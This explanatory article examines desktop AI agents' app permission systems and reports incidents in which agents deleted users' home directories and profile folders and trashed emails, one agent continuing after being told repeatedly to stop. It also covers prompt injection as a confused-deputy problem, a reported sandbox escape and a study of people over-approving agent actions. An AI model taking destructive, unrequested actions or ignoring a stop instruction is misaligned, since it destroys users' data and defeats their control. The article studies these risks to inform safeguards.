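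Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to a weaker model contributed, since Fable might have noticed the reused variable. That is the outlet's inference, and stronger models have made similar mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes another unverified account, from a Reddit user who asked Opus 5 for a backup that same month. The agent decided that it had put the backup in the wrong place and tried to remove it. Working in a shell that writes Windows paths in the Unix style, it deleted the user's profile folder, apparently mistaking it for the backup.

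More users lost data in July while using GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model. Matt Shumer, an AI investor, had Codex do a cleanup task on his Mac. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a second agent that Codex had started for review misread `$HOME` and ran `rm -rf` on his home directory. Shumer stopped it after it had deleted most of the files there. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that he acknowledged using full-access mode. The article also describes two more complaints. Bruno Lemos, a Brazilian developer, said the model had run destructive tests on a live database and emptied its tables, and a user named Kudish recovered his data from backups.

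Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI wrote, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), that the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions by Codex. These most commonly occurred when the user had enabled full access and Codex was running without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to change $HOME, the shell variable that holds the path of the user's home directory, to point to a temporary directory, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Such a change can apply to only one command or session, so a later cleanup command that uses $HOME may reach the original folder.

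Sottiaux's statement confirms that the failure happens and roughly how, but not the details of any one user's story. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says such deletions are extremely rare but shouldn't happen even in unprotected mode, and it has promised extra safeguards and clearer guidance. "A handful" again gives no rate. OpenAI had some warning of the wider problem. Its safety report on the model, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), came out on 9 July, the day before the date the database gives for Shumer's loss. According to The Decoder's summary, the report documents that the model may look for a way round an obstacle and take destructive action instead of asking.

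### The inbox and the lost instruction

In Summer Yue's case, the data was email, and the agent lost an instruction rather than running a command on the wrong target. Yue directs alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, at Meta's Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026 she was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini with access to her email. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

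Yue had reason to trust this arrangement because it had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that her real inbox, which was far larger, filled the model's context and triggered compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the session with a summary. By Yue's account, the summary left out her instruction to wait, but the agent continued with the task. A trial on the small inbox could not have revealed this fault, because it appears only when the session grows long.

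Yue's screenshots show the agent running typed Gmail commands, one with a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on its "keep list". She asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then told it to stop three times in the next three minutes. It kept going until she ran to the Mac mini and ended the processes there. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told her OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". None of her messages shown on Willison's page consisted of that word alone.

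Reports differ on how much email she lost. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, told the Mobile World Congress that the agent had deleted the entire inbox (quoted in Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent attempted to delete emails. The Daily Star reported that hundreds of messages were trashed or archived. Much of the damage may have been reversible, since archived messages stay in the account and a user can normally move mail back out of the trash, but none of these sources reports whether she restored the messages.

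The compaction explanation is also incomplete. When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. That reply is weak evidence against compaction as the cause, because her question restated the instruction and a model's account of its earlier behaviour is unreliable. Yue wasn't sure she had found the full cause. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find from the agent's files, but may have missed one. After the incident, the agent wrote her rule into a permanent memory file, which compaction does not erase, but the model could still fail to follow it.

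### Losses caused by clicks

All of these named losses came through shell commands or scripts, which app approvals do not cover. This includes Yue's, although the agent could in principle have clicked buttons in a mail program instead. Davidov's loss also happened about six weeks before Claude could operate users' Macs.

None of the cases involved a click in an app the user had approved. This is weak evidence that such losses are rare, because Zhong and colleagues studied only access to files and treated other interfaces as a separate problem. Their collection also ended in March 2026, just as Claude gained screen control and before Codex did, so it could hardly have included damage done that way. Most of their reports came from programmers, who know where to file a complaint and can usually include the exact command. A click leaves less of a record, so someone who notices a missing calendar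 entry a week later may not be able to tell whether the agent removed it, a sync error did, or they did it themselves.

Some of these causes would also apply to agents that control the screen. A model using a mouse can have the wrong goal, exceed its scope or lose an instruction as easily as one using a shell. Misplaced quotation marks, an unmarked "~" and a reused variable are specific to commands and scripts, but an agent that clicks can make equivalent errors, such as misreading a label or clicking the neighbouring button. The damage would probably differ too. A single click rarely removes 48,000 files, unless it empties the Trash or deletes a synced folder, but it is enough to send a message or submit a form.

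## How can approving one app let the agent affect another?

An app approval does not stop one program from triggering actions in another. Anthropic's help page on Claude's screen control gives the example of a user who has approved an email program but not Chrome. If Claude clicks a link in a message, the link may still open in Chrome. Anthropic says it can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but "can't stop the link from opening".

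This happens because the harness controls only the click, which it delivers to the email program the user has approved. The email program recognises a web address and passes it to the operating system. The operating system treats this as an ordinary request from an email program and opens the address in the default browser.

Adding Chrome to the denied list does not help either. The harness rejects Claude's requests to use apps on the list, but in this case Claude never asks to use Chrome. This is one way Claude can affect a denied app "indirectly", in the words of Anthropic's manual.

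### Seeing, input and effect

Refusing an agent access to Chrome stops it from seeing the app or sending input to it, but doesn't stop it from affecting Chrome in other ways. A user who refuses access may reasonably expect the agent to have no effect on Chrome at all.

| Power | What app approval does | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing: receiving the contents of an app's window | The harness hides unapproved windows or keeps them out of the model's view | Claude does not see the page in Chrome |
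| Input: clicking or typing in an app | The harness blocks input to unapproved apps | Claude cannot click or type in Chrome |
| Effect: changing what an app does or holds | Nothing, if the change starts in an approved app | Chrome opens and loads the page |

This distinction explains how two statements in OpenAI's instructions for Codex can both be true. OpenAI says Codex can see and act only in the apps the user allows. It also warns that screen control can affect apps and system settings outside the user's current project.

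*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes a program's permissions from its authority. Permissions are the actions the program may perform on things it can reach directly, while authority also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. In the paper's example, Bob has no permission to read a system's password file, but Alice does, and she sends him copies. Bob therefore has authority to read the file without permission to open it. In these terms, app approval limits the agent's permissions but only partly limits its authority.

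Authority is harder to limit than permissions because it depends on how other programs behave. Miller and Shapiro explain that permissions alone can give an upper bound on a program's authority, if we allow for every effect that could pass from one program to the next. On an ordinary desktop, that bound would include most of what the user can do, so it has little practical use. A tighter bound requires facts about particular programs, such as whether an email program requires confirmation before opening an attachment. The maker of a harness can list the apps a user has approved but can't know how every program on the machine will respond to every click.

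Bob's case also shows that an approved app can reveal information from an unapproved one. If a user approves a file manager but not a word processor, the file manager may still show previews of the word processor's documents. The harness controls which windows the model sees, but not where the information in them came from. Anthropic advises users to close sensitive files and apps before letting Claude use the computer.

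### Ordinary routes between apps

Opening a file can launch another app, much as clicking a link can. When someone double-clicks an attachment, the operating system opens it in whichever program it associates with that type of file. Changes made in one app can also show up in another later. If the user approves only a spreadsheet program and the agent changes a figure there, a presentation that takes its numbers from that spreadsheet may show the new figure the next time the user opens it.

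Some programs exist to control the rest of the machine. Anthropic adds a warning to the approval prompt for three kinds of program:

- Terminals and programmers' editors are "equivalent to shell access", because they can run typed commands.
- Finder can read or write any file.
- System Settings can change how the whole computer works.

A user cannot always tell from these programs' names how much else they can affect. VS Code looks like a text editor but has a built-in terminal, so Anthropic groups it with the Mac's own Terminal. OpenAI does not let Codex operate terminal programs through the screen, because doing so could bypass its security policies. Approving Finder also lets Claude click the desktop and the Dock, the row of icons Mac users click to open other programs. A change in System Settings can alter how other apps behave. If an agent changes the default browser, for instance, links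 the user clicks in other apps will open in the new one.

A browser has a similarly wide reach because it is signed in to the user's accounts. A harness that approves access app by app treats Chrome as one app, even though the user may have a bank, a shop and a work mailbox open in it. If a user refuses Codex access to the Slack app but lets it use a browser signed in to Slack, Codex can still reach the same messages. OpenAI therefore advises users to review Codex's actions on websites as they would their own.

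How much an agent can do in a browser depends on which logins the browser holds. The browser inside Anthropic's desktop program uses a clean profile, with none of the user's saved logins or history. Anthropic's Chrome extension shares the user's existing logins, and Anthropic recommends it when the user wants Claude to act as them.

The clipboard connects almost every app on the machine because people use it to move text and images between them. OpenAI lists it among the things Codex can interact with in an app, and Anthropic treats clipboard access as an extra permission, shown separately in Claude's approval prompt. An agent with this access could paste something the user had copied from an unapproved app, perhaps a password. The agent can also change what the user pastes into another app. If the user copies a bank account number and the agent then copies a paragraph in another window,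 the user will paste that paragraph into the payment form unless the harness has restored the old contents. This is more likely when the agent works in the background while the user keeps typing.

An agent's changes to files in a synced folder can spread to other computers, including ones with no agent on them. For example, when an agent saves a document there using an approved word processor, a separate sync program uploads the change. The change can then reach the user's other devices and anyone who shares the file, as with the OneDrive deletions described earlier. The user never sees a prompt about the sync program because the agent doesn't view or click in it.

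These routes exist because people want their apps to work together, and none of them requires a fault in any program. Blocking them all would also prevent much of what users want an agent to do.

### A link that acts when it loads

The email example becomes more serious if opening the page does something the user can't undo, as in the following invented case.

A woman rents an allotment, a garden plot with a long waiting list. She starts a request on the council's website to end her tenancy, then has second thoughts. The council emails her a link to confirm the request, and she doesn't click it. Later she asks Claude to go through the week's email and summarise anything important. She gives Claude access to her email program but not to Chrome.

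1. Claude finds the council's message and clicks the link to look for the terms of the cancellation.
2. The email program passes the address to the operating system, and Chrome opens it.
3. The address includes a code that identifies her request. The council's site confirms the cancellation as soon as the page loads.
4. Chrome shows a message saying that the tenancy has ended, but the harness keeps this window out of Claude's view.
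5. Claude's next screenshot shows the email program much as it was before. Claude takes the link to be broken, moves on and finishes the summary.
6. The council gives the plot to the next person on the list.

The woman can close the tab, delete the email and withdraw Claude's access to the email program, but none of this gets the plot back.

Hiding Chrome protects whatever else she had open in the browser, but it also hides the evidence that the click did something. An agent that checks its work by looking at the screen can't notice an effect in a window it isn't allowed to see. If she had approved Chrome, Claude would still have ended the tenancy, but it might then have read the message and told her about it, perhaps in time for her to call the council.

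Following a link is supposed to retrieve information, not trigger other actions. A browser normally loads a page with a GET request, which web standards class as "safe", meaning that the sender is asking only to read. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference for web developers, explains that browsers can therefore fetch pages in advance without risking harm. *Safe interactions*, from the web standards organisation W3C, says it is wrong to publish a link that subscribes people to a mailing list or charges their credit card when they follow it. However, nothing enforces this convention. A programming book published by O'Reilly points out that a safe request may still cause an action, because the site's developers decide what the request does.

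The convention has failed with email unsubscribe links. *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (Levine and Herkula, 2017) explains that anti-spam software often fetches every web address in a message's headers, the technical fields that accompany the text. Some of those addresses are unsubscribe links, so the software sometimes removed people from mailing lists without any action on their part. Senders had no mechanical way to tell an automatic fetch from a person's click, so they added a page with a confirmation button, which they assumed software would not press.

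Levine and Herkula's standard lets email programs unsubscribe people without that page. The program sends a different type of request, called POST, and may do so only with the user's consent. The link's address must identify both the recipient and the list, and the request must not include the user's login cookies, so the link works whether or not the user is signed in. If the council's link worked the same way, signing out of the council's website wouldn't have saved the allotment.

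Levine and Herkula give no figure for how often accidental unsubscriptions happened, and people can usually reverse one by signing up again. Their account shows that software can trigger an action just by loading a link, but it does not show that links like the council's are common.

A confirmation page would have protected the woman in the example. Claude could have opened the page in Chrome, but it couldn't have pressed the button without approval for Chrome. This protection is weaker when an agent is allowed to click in the browser, because senders can no longer assume that software won't press the button.

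### Ambient authority

The email program opened the link without checking whether the click came from the woman or from an agent with narrower permissions. It was running in her account, so it could open any link that she could. Security researchers call this ambient authority. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user", and compares it to a building without keys, where doors open automatically for people who are allowed through. Unix systems, including macOS, handle files this way. A program asks to open a file without specifying which of its rights it is relying on.

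Desktop programs have traditionally had far more of this power than they need. Miller and Shapiro give the example of the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in its own window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game. On the systems of 2003, it ran with all of the user's authority and could have read their email. macOS has since begun asking for the user's consent before granting programs some of these powers, but a desktop agent can't work without some of the broadest ones.

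Miller and Shapiro also show why a program may need broad access to do a small job. They compare two Unix commands that copy a file:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two names. The program has to find and open the files itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name.
- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` makes the shell open the two files first and hand them to the program. The program still runs with all of the user's authority, but it needs only those two files.

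Like `cp`, a desktop agent has to work out what its input refers to. When a user asks it to "put these receipts into the expenses program", the agent has to identify the files and the program. Until it does, nobody can say exactly what access the task requires. App approval narrows the choice to a few programs, but each still runs with the user's ambient authority.

### The confused deputy

Ambient authority becomes more dangerous when a program acts for more than one party. The standard example, which Hardy calls a "nearly true story" in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

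Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX so that it could record statistics on how customers used the programming language. SYSX held both the statistics file and the billing file. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The compiler overwrote the billing file, and Tymshare lost the billing information.

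Hardy finds problems with each obvious fix. Barring the compiler from writing outside the customer's directory would block writes that customers have good reasons to make. Barring it from writing to any file in SYSX would block customers who might have legitimate access there. Protecting the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

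He concludes that the compiler was confused because it had authority from two sources. The customer's authority was meant for the debugging output and Tymshare's for the statistics. The compiler could not specify which authority it was using, so the operating system accepted either. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler switch between the two, but some of its other programs turned out to need more than two.

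The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written. According to Hardy, it became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra right. Similarly, the email program behaves correctly when it opens a link at a click, provided the person clicking is free to use both programs. This causes trouble only when an agent that has permission for just one of the programs can click too.

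### Does the idea fit an honest agent?

The compiler wrote to a file that the customer had no right to change. The allotment case is different, because the woman had the right to open the link and confirm the cancellation. Claude was also trying to do what she had asked, and nobody was attacking her.

Under the stricter definitions, this means Claude was not a confused deputy. Miller and colleagues say that a confused deputy is one that someone "has manipulated" into using its authority inappropriately, and nobody manipulated Claude. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives a formal definition that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. It has four conditions, which involve a requester *U*, a deputy *D*, and a privilege (*o*, *r*), the right to perform operation *o* on resource *r*:

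1. *U* does not have the privilege.
2. *D* has it.
3. *U* sends *D* a request.
4. As a consequence, *D* uses the privilege.

Whether an event meets the first condition depends on who counts as the requester.

| Case | Requester | Deputy | Does the requester lack the right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy's story | Customer | Compiler | Yes |
| Allotment, the task as a whole | User | Claude | No, she may confirm her own cancellation |
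| Allotment, the click alone | Claude | Email program | Yes under the app approvals, no under macOS's permissions |
| A message with a planted instruction | Sender | Claude | Yes |

The click, considered alone, is the closest match without an attacker. The harness forbids Claude to use Chrome, but the email program is allowed to open links there, so when Claude clicks a link, the page loads. On this reading, the email program is the deputy. But macOS has already given Claude's program the right to control other apps, so the first condition holds only if the harness's rules count as the limits on Claude's privileges. Miller and Shapiro make the general point that permission, unlike authority, depends on which system's rules one considers. Here, Claude could make Chrome load the page under either set of rules.

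Another idea in Gallo's model fits the honest agent better. People can select only some of their rights for a particular request, and no later step should use more than they selected. If *C*ᵢ is the set of rights available at step *i*, the rule is *C*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *C*ᵢ, so the set can never grow. The woman had the right to use Chrome, but she approved only the email program for this task. If that approval counts as her selection, the set grew when the email program passed the link on. The action stayed within her own rights but went beyond what she delegated.

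The original idea of the confused deputy fits cases involving an attacker. The sender of a message has no right to act in the recipient's accounts, but an agent working in those accounts may follow an instruction hidden in the message. For this reason, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. They argue that agents bring the problem back because the user who makes a request, the model that chooses the action, the program that holds the login and the service that carries out the action may all be separate. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) found that text on a web page could lead browser agents to approve access to a user's account that the user's task did not mention.

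The difference between the two situations affects the choice of safeguard. Anthropic scans for signs of prompt injection while Claude uses the computer, which may catch an instruction planted by an attacker. The scan would find no injection in the council's email, which contains a genuine link to a request the woman had started herself.

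## What do app permission settings guarantee?

The app permission settings in Claude and Codex limit which apps the agent can click and type in. They guarantee much less about what the agent does inside an approved app, and they don't stop its actions there from affecting other apps. Anthropic and OpenAI revise the rules often, so a rule may no longer hold six months later. Their documentation describes intended behaviour, so it is weaker evidence than a test.

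### Claude's three levels of control

The first time Claude needs to use an app, the harness shows a prompt with two choices, "Allow for this session" and "Deny". According to Anthropic's manual for Claude Code, as of 20 September 2026, the prompt also shows the level of control Claude will get. Anthropic sets this level for each type of app, and the user can't change it.

| Level | Which apps | What Claude can do there |
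|---|---|---|
| View only | Web browsers and trading apps | Look at the window without acting in it |
| Click only | Terminals and code editors | Use the mouse to click and scroll, with the keyboard blocked |
| Full control | All other apps | Use both mouse and keyboard, including dragging and shortcuts |

The limit on browsers steers Claude towards separate browser tools, which have their own permissions, so Claude can still use the web. In the browser built into Anthropic's desktop program, the user approves each website, either once or permanently, and each subdomain needs its own approval. As of 10 November, Anthropic also says that Claude won't buy anything or create an account without the user's input, even on an approved site.

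Claude can also work in the user's own Chrome through an extension. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* (August 2026) describes three modes for the extension. The user can approve each action, let Claude review its own actions, or choose "Skip all approvals", which removes both checks. The protection for a click on a web page therefore depends on which browser tool Claude uses and which mode the user chose.

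Full control applies to many apps where a mistake could be permanent, including mail programs and, going by the table, a bank's own desktop app. Anthropic advises users not to give Claude access to banking, healthcare or government apps, but leaves the decision to them.

Anthropic has published two different rules for trading apps. The September manual describes them as view-only, while Anthropic's help page for Cowork, as of 14 November, lists investment, trading and cryptocurrency apps as blocked by default. Either Anthropic tightened the rule in between or the two products differ. A user who wants to keep Claude out of a brokerage app can add it to the denied list, and the harness will then refuse Claude's requests for it without asking the user. The terminal version of Claude Code didn't yet have this list in June.

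App approvals in Claude Code last for the session. A session is a conversation with no fixed length, so an approval the user gave for one small step may still apply hours later, when Claude has moved on to a different part of the task. In sessions started through Dispatch, a feature for sending Claude tasks from a phone, approvals expire after 30 minutes.

### Which windows Claude can see

According to Anthropic's manual in September, the harness hid the user's other windows while Claude worked and restored them afterwards. By 10 November, Anthropic had added the condition that the harness hides them only when screen control is not running in the background. Background work is the default on macOS 15 or later, so on a recent Mac the harness normally doesn't hide the other windows.

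The harness then has to keep them out of the model's view in some other way. Anthropic says it can do this for a Chrome window that opens from a link, but warns on the same page that Claude can see "any information visible on your screen or those apps" (the apps the user has approved). A user with a confidential document open would be safer assuming that Claude might see it.

If a task needs the whole screen, Claude asks before taking over for the first time in each session. Users can turn off background work by choosing a setting called "Full control". This setting determines how Claude shares the screen with the user, and is easily confused with the full-control level in the table, which covers what Claude can do in a particular app.

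### Approvals in Codex

Codex also asks before it uses an app. According to OpenAI's instructions of 26 May 2026, choosing "Always allow" lets Codex use the app in future tasks without asking again, until the user removes the app from a list in the settings. OpenAI advises choosing this only for apps the user trusts Codex to operate automatically. Later tasks may be very different from the first. Someone who chose "Always allow" so that Codex could look up a date in their calendar has also let it delete appointments in a task next month.

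The Codex app has since become part of a new ChatGPT desktop app, as OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app* (2026) explains. In its settings, users choose which apps are allowed and review permanent approvals, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* (August 2026). One setting lets ChatGPT control "any app". Barry Collins tried it for TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* (July 2026) and saw ChatGPT operate Spotify, the design program InDesign and the Mac App Store.

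Codex can't operate terminal programs or its own app, log in as an administrator, or accept the computer's security and privacy prompts, even with the user's approval. These rules protect the permission system, because an agent that could click "Allow" on its own prompts could give itself more access.

The terminal version of Anthropic's Claude Code has related protections. The harness leaves the terminal window out of Claude's screenshots, so Claude doesn't see the prompts there. Pressing Esc stops the agent, and the harness intercepts the key so that a planted instruction can't make Claude dismiss a dialog with it.

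OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions", September 2026) describes two parts of the separate settings for files and shell commands. A sandbox determines which files and network resources the agent can reach, and approvals determine when it pauses to ask for permission. In "Full access" mode, the agent can edit any file and run commands without asking.

Collins turned on "any app" but left the file and command settings at their default. ChatGPT still asked before it wrote files, edited them or opened apps, so often that it nearly irritated him. This doesn't show that it would ask before a risky click. When he had it make a Keynote presentation, ChatGPT seemed to build the file itself and use Keynote only to convert it, so some of the prompts may have come from the file settings. macOS also required his permission before ChatGPT could control Keynote, even with "any app" on.

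### Working while the user is away

Codex can also operate apps while the Mac is locked, as MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* reported on 22 May 2026. The user has to turn this feature on first. They can then send a task from a phone, and when Codex needs an app on the locked Mac, OpenAI describes these steps:

1. Codex checks that the attempt to unlock the Mac belongs to an active, trusted task.
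2. It unlocks the Mac for a short time and covers every display.
3. If it detects someone using the keyboard or pointer, it locks the Mac again. It won't unlock the Mac automatically until the user has unlocked it by hand.

These safeguards protect the Mac from someone who walks up to it, but not the user from the agent's mistakes. Covering the displays hides the desktop from passers-by, but would also stop the user from watching the agent's clicks on the Mac's own screen. OpenAI advises users to stay present when a task involves payments, credentials or security settings, which is hard to do from a phone.

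Claude can keep working after the user steps away, but Anthropic says the computer must be awake with the desktop program open. Cowork can also run tasks on a schedule. As of 23 October 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* advises against scheduling anything that is difficult to undo, such as sending messages or making purchases.

### Limits set by an employer

Companies that use Codex can set limits their staff can't loosen. As of 19 November, OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* explains that administrators can block all desktop apps except those on a list. If one rule allows an app and another blocks it, the app is blocked. For ordinary Windows programs, the rule checks the verified publisher and product details, because a filename would be easy to imitate. Administrators can also stop staff from saving "Always allow" approvals.

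Administrators have finer control over websites than over desktop apps. They can let Codex open a site but block uploads to it, whereas a rule for a desktop app either allows or blocks the whole app. They can also stop staff from enabling locked use, but this doesn't turn it off for anyone who has already enabled it.

Anthropic doesn't offer screen control on its Team and Enterprise plans, so organisations on those plans have no app rules to set.

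### Narrower approvals in other products

Some agents ask the user to approve something narrower than access to a whole app. OpenWork's *Work in desktop apps* (September 2026) describes a Mac agent that lets the user approve a window and choose how the agent can help with it. Vellum, which makes another desktop agent, said in August that its agent asks for approval before each action. A prompt before every click would give the user a chance to reject a click on "Delete", but the user would also have to approve every harmless click and might stop reading the prompts.

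In Microsoft's Copilot Actions, as described earlier, Windows itself enforces the main boundary.

### What users might assume

The table compares what someone might expect after approving one app and refusing the rest with what Anthropic and OpenAI state.

| Assumption | Claude | Codex | What upholds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't see other apps | Partly: the harness can withhold unapproved windows, but information visible on the screen may still reach Claude | Stated | Harness |
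| It can't click or type in other apps | Stated | Stated | Harness |
| It can't affect other apps | Not promised: even a denied app may change | Not promised: other apps and system settings may change | Nothing in the app approval |
| It won't delete anything in an approved app | Not promised: training discourages deleting files | Not promised: Codex "may" ask before a disruptive action | Claude's training; for Codex, a possible prompt |
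| It won't act in signed-in accounts | Not promised: screen control can't click in browsers, but Claude can use signed-in desktop apps and the Chrome extension | Not promised: websites may treat its clicks as the user's | Harness for the browser limit; site approvals, classifiers and training for some other actions |
| Consent expires | After the session, or 30 minutes with Dispatch | Not if the user chose "Always allow" | Harness |

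The strongest guarantees depend on the harness. If the harness finds that the user hasn't approved an app, it can refuse a click there, regardless of the model's intentions or any instructions the model has read on a web page. A fault in the harness could still let a click through, although macOS sometimes adds its own check, as with the Keynote prompt.

Classifiers and training give weaker protection. A classifier estimates whether something looks dangerous, so it can miss threats such as planted instructions. Training makes some actions less likely without ruling them out. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid trading stocks, entering sensitive data and collecting images of faces, but says these limits "aren't absolute" and tells users not to treat them as a substitute for blocking a sensitive app. OpenAI says Codex may ask before "sensitive or disruptive actions", but it doesn't list those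 actions or promise that Codex will ask.

Technical barriers can also fail. According to OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files*, researchers reported in July 2026 a flaw that let Claude Cowork escape its sandbox on Macs, and Anthropic has since addressed it.

### Why limits on clicks don't limit effects

Claude's levels of control restrict its use of the mouse and keyboard, but the effect of a click depends on the app. With click-only access to a code editor, Claude can't type a new command into the editor's terminal. This restriction matters because a typed command can do almost anything the user can. But many editors have a Run button, and clicking it starts the open program, which might delete files or send data over the internet. Clicking another button may discard a day's changes.

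View-only access limits what Claude can do in an app, but not what it can do elsewhere with the information it reads there. Suppose a user approves a browser, which Claude can only view, and a mail program, in which it can type. Claude can't click on a bank page open in the browser, but it can read the balance and send it in an email without exceeding its permissions for either app.

Full control doesn't distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones, because the harness usually can't detect what a button does. OpenAI's rule for uploads shows that some browser actions can be restricted separately.

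Expiry has a similar limitation. When a 30-minute approval runs out, Claude can no longer click in the app, but any message it sent in the first minute stays sent.

### Deletion through the screen

In its Cowork safety advice, Anthropic says that Claude asks before using each app, but that it controls the screen "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools". This probably means that once the user approves an app, Claude's individual clicks in it don't go through those checks.

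Cowork's file operations go through stricter permission checks, and its code runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers. The user has to choose "Allow" before Claude permanently deletes a file, even in the mode that skips all other approvals.

Suppose Claude decides to delete a folder of old invoices. If it uses Cowork's file tools, the user should see a prompt before it deletes the folder permanently. But if Claude moves the folder to the Trash in Finder and then empties the Trash, the only prompt may be the one the user already answered when approving Finder. Given the warning about missing checks, a user would be unwise to count on another prompt, even though Anthropic's statement that Claude "always asks before permanently deleting files" could be read to include deletion by clicking.

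Even read broadly, the promise covers only the permanent deletion of files. It doesn't mention overwriting a spreadsheet, deleting a calendar entry or emptying a mail folder. A prompt also doesn't protect users if the agent deletes something other than what they approved. Nick Davidov approved deleting temporary files, but the agent deleted his wife's photographs.

Anthropic recommends switching to "Manually approve" when mistakes would be hard to undo. Its warning suggests this mode may not add a prompt before each click, so a user who wants to check an email before it goes out may have to watch Claude write it.

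### The case for approving by app

Anthropic and OpenAI can fairly argue that app approvals reduce the damage an agent can do. If a user approves only a spreadsheet program, the harness should block clicks in their password manager, even if the model has misunderstood the task or is following an attacker's instruction. Built-in restrictions also protect people who approve too much. For example, Codex isn't permitted to accept a macOS security prompt, even when the user has allowed it to use every app.

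App-level permissions also suit what people know about their software, since most users know roughly what their calendar program is for but would struggle to set rules for every button in it. Approving each action would be more precise, but a task with dozens of clicks could require dozens of decisions.

Both companies also disclose the main gaps in their permission settings. For example, Anthropic warns about denied apps, and OpenAI warns about signed-in websites. OpenAI tells users to cancel a task if Codex starts working in the wrong window, but it doesn't say whether that window could belong to an app the user never approved.

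These warnings are mostly in help pages, which a user may not have read when the prompt appears. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude's prompt can show the app's name, the level of control, requests for extra permissions such as clipboard access, and the number of other apps the harness will hide. The prompt includes an extra warning for terminals, file managers and system settings, but the documentation lists no such warning for mail programs, even though a link in an email can open a browser the user hasn't approved. Anthropic nevertheless tells users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including messages, purchases and actions it takes through the screen.

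## Do people notice what they are approving?

People often don't notice what they are approving, and sometimes they notice and approve it anyway. In two experiments from 2026, participants approved between 24 and 67 per cent of the actions that broke or went beyond the user's instructions, depending on how the agent asked for permission.

An approval can fail because the user has seen so many prompts that they no longer read them, or because the prompt gives too little information for even a careful reader to judge the action. It can also fail because the user consents before anyone knows what harmful action the approval will cover, as happens when they approve a whole app.

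### Eighteen actions in one simulated day

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three permission systems in a study of 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each participant supervised a scripted assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of its 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet, went beyond what the user had asked for, which Yan calls overreach.

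- **Approving every action:** 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions one at a time.
- **Automatic review:** 44 people saw prompts for only ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach. A model had allowed the other eight.
- **User-written rules:** 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five routine actions outside these categories ran automatically.

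Every prompt described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved, so participants didn't have to decipher a command. Yan measured both how much overreach each group blocked and how many necessary actions it completed, because a participant could block all overreach by refusing everything. She also counted prompts and timed the participants' decisions, including the time they spent writing rules.

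People asked to approve each action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach, compared with 53.9 per cent with automatic review and 39.6 per cent with user-written rules. After statistical adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group asked about each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the automatic review group, but that difference was not statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed nearly all the necessary actions. Writing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the average time only from 142 seconds to 129.

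The table shows how often participants approved each overreach action when a prompt appeared. The totals in the last column vary because people in the rules group saw a prompt only if their rule was "ask".

| Action the user had not asked for | Approving every action | Automatic review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 37 of 44 (84%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
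| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 16 of 44 (36%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
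| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
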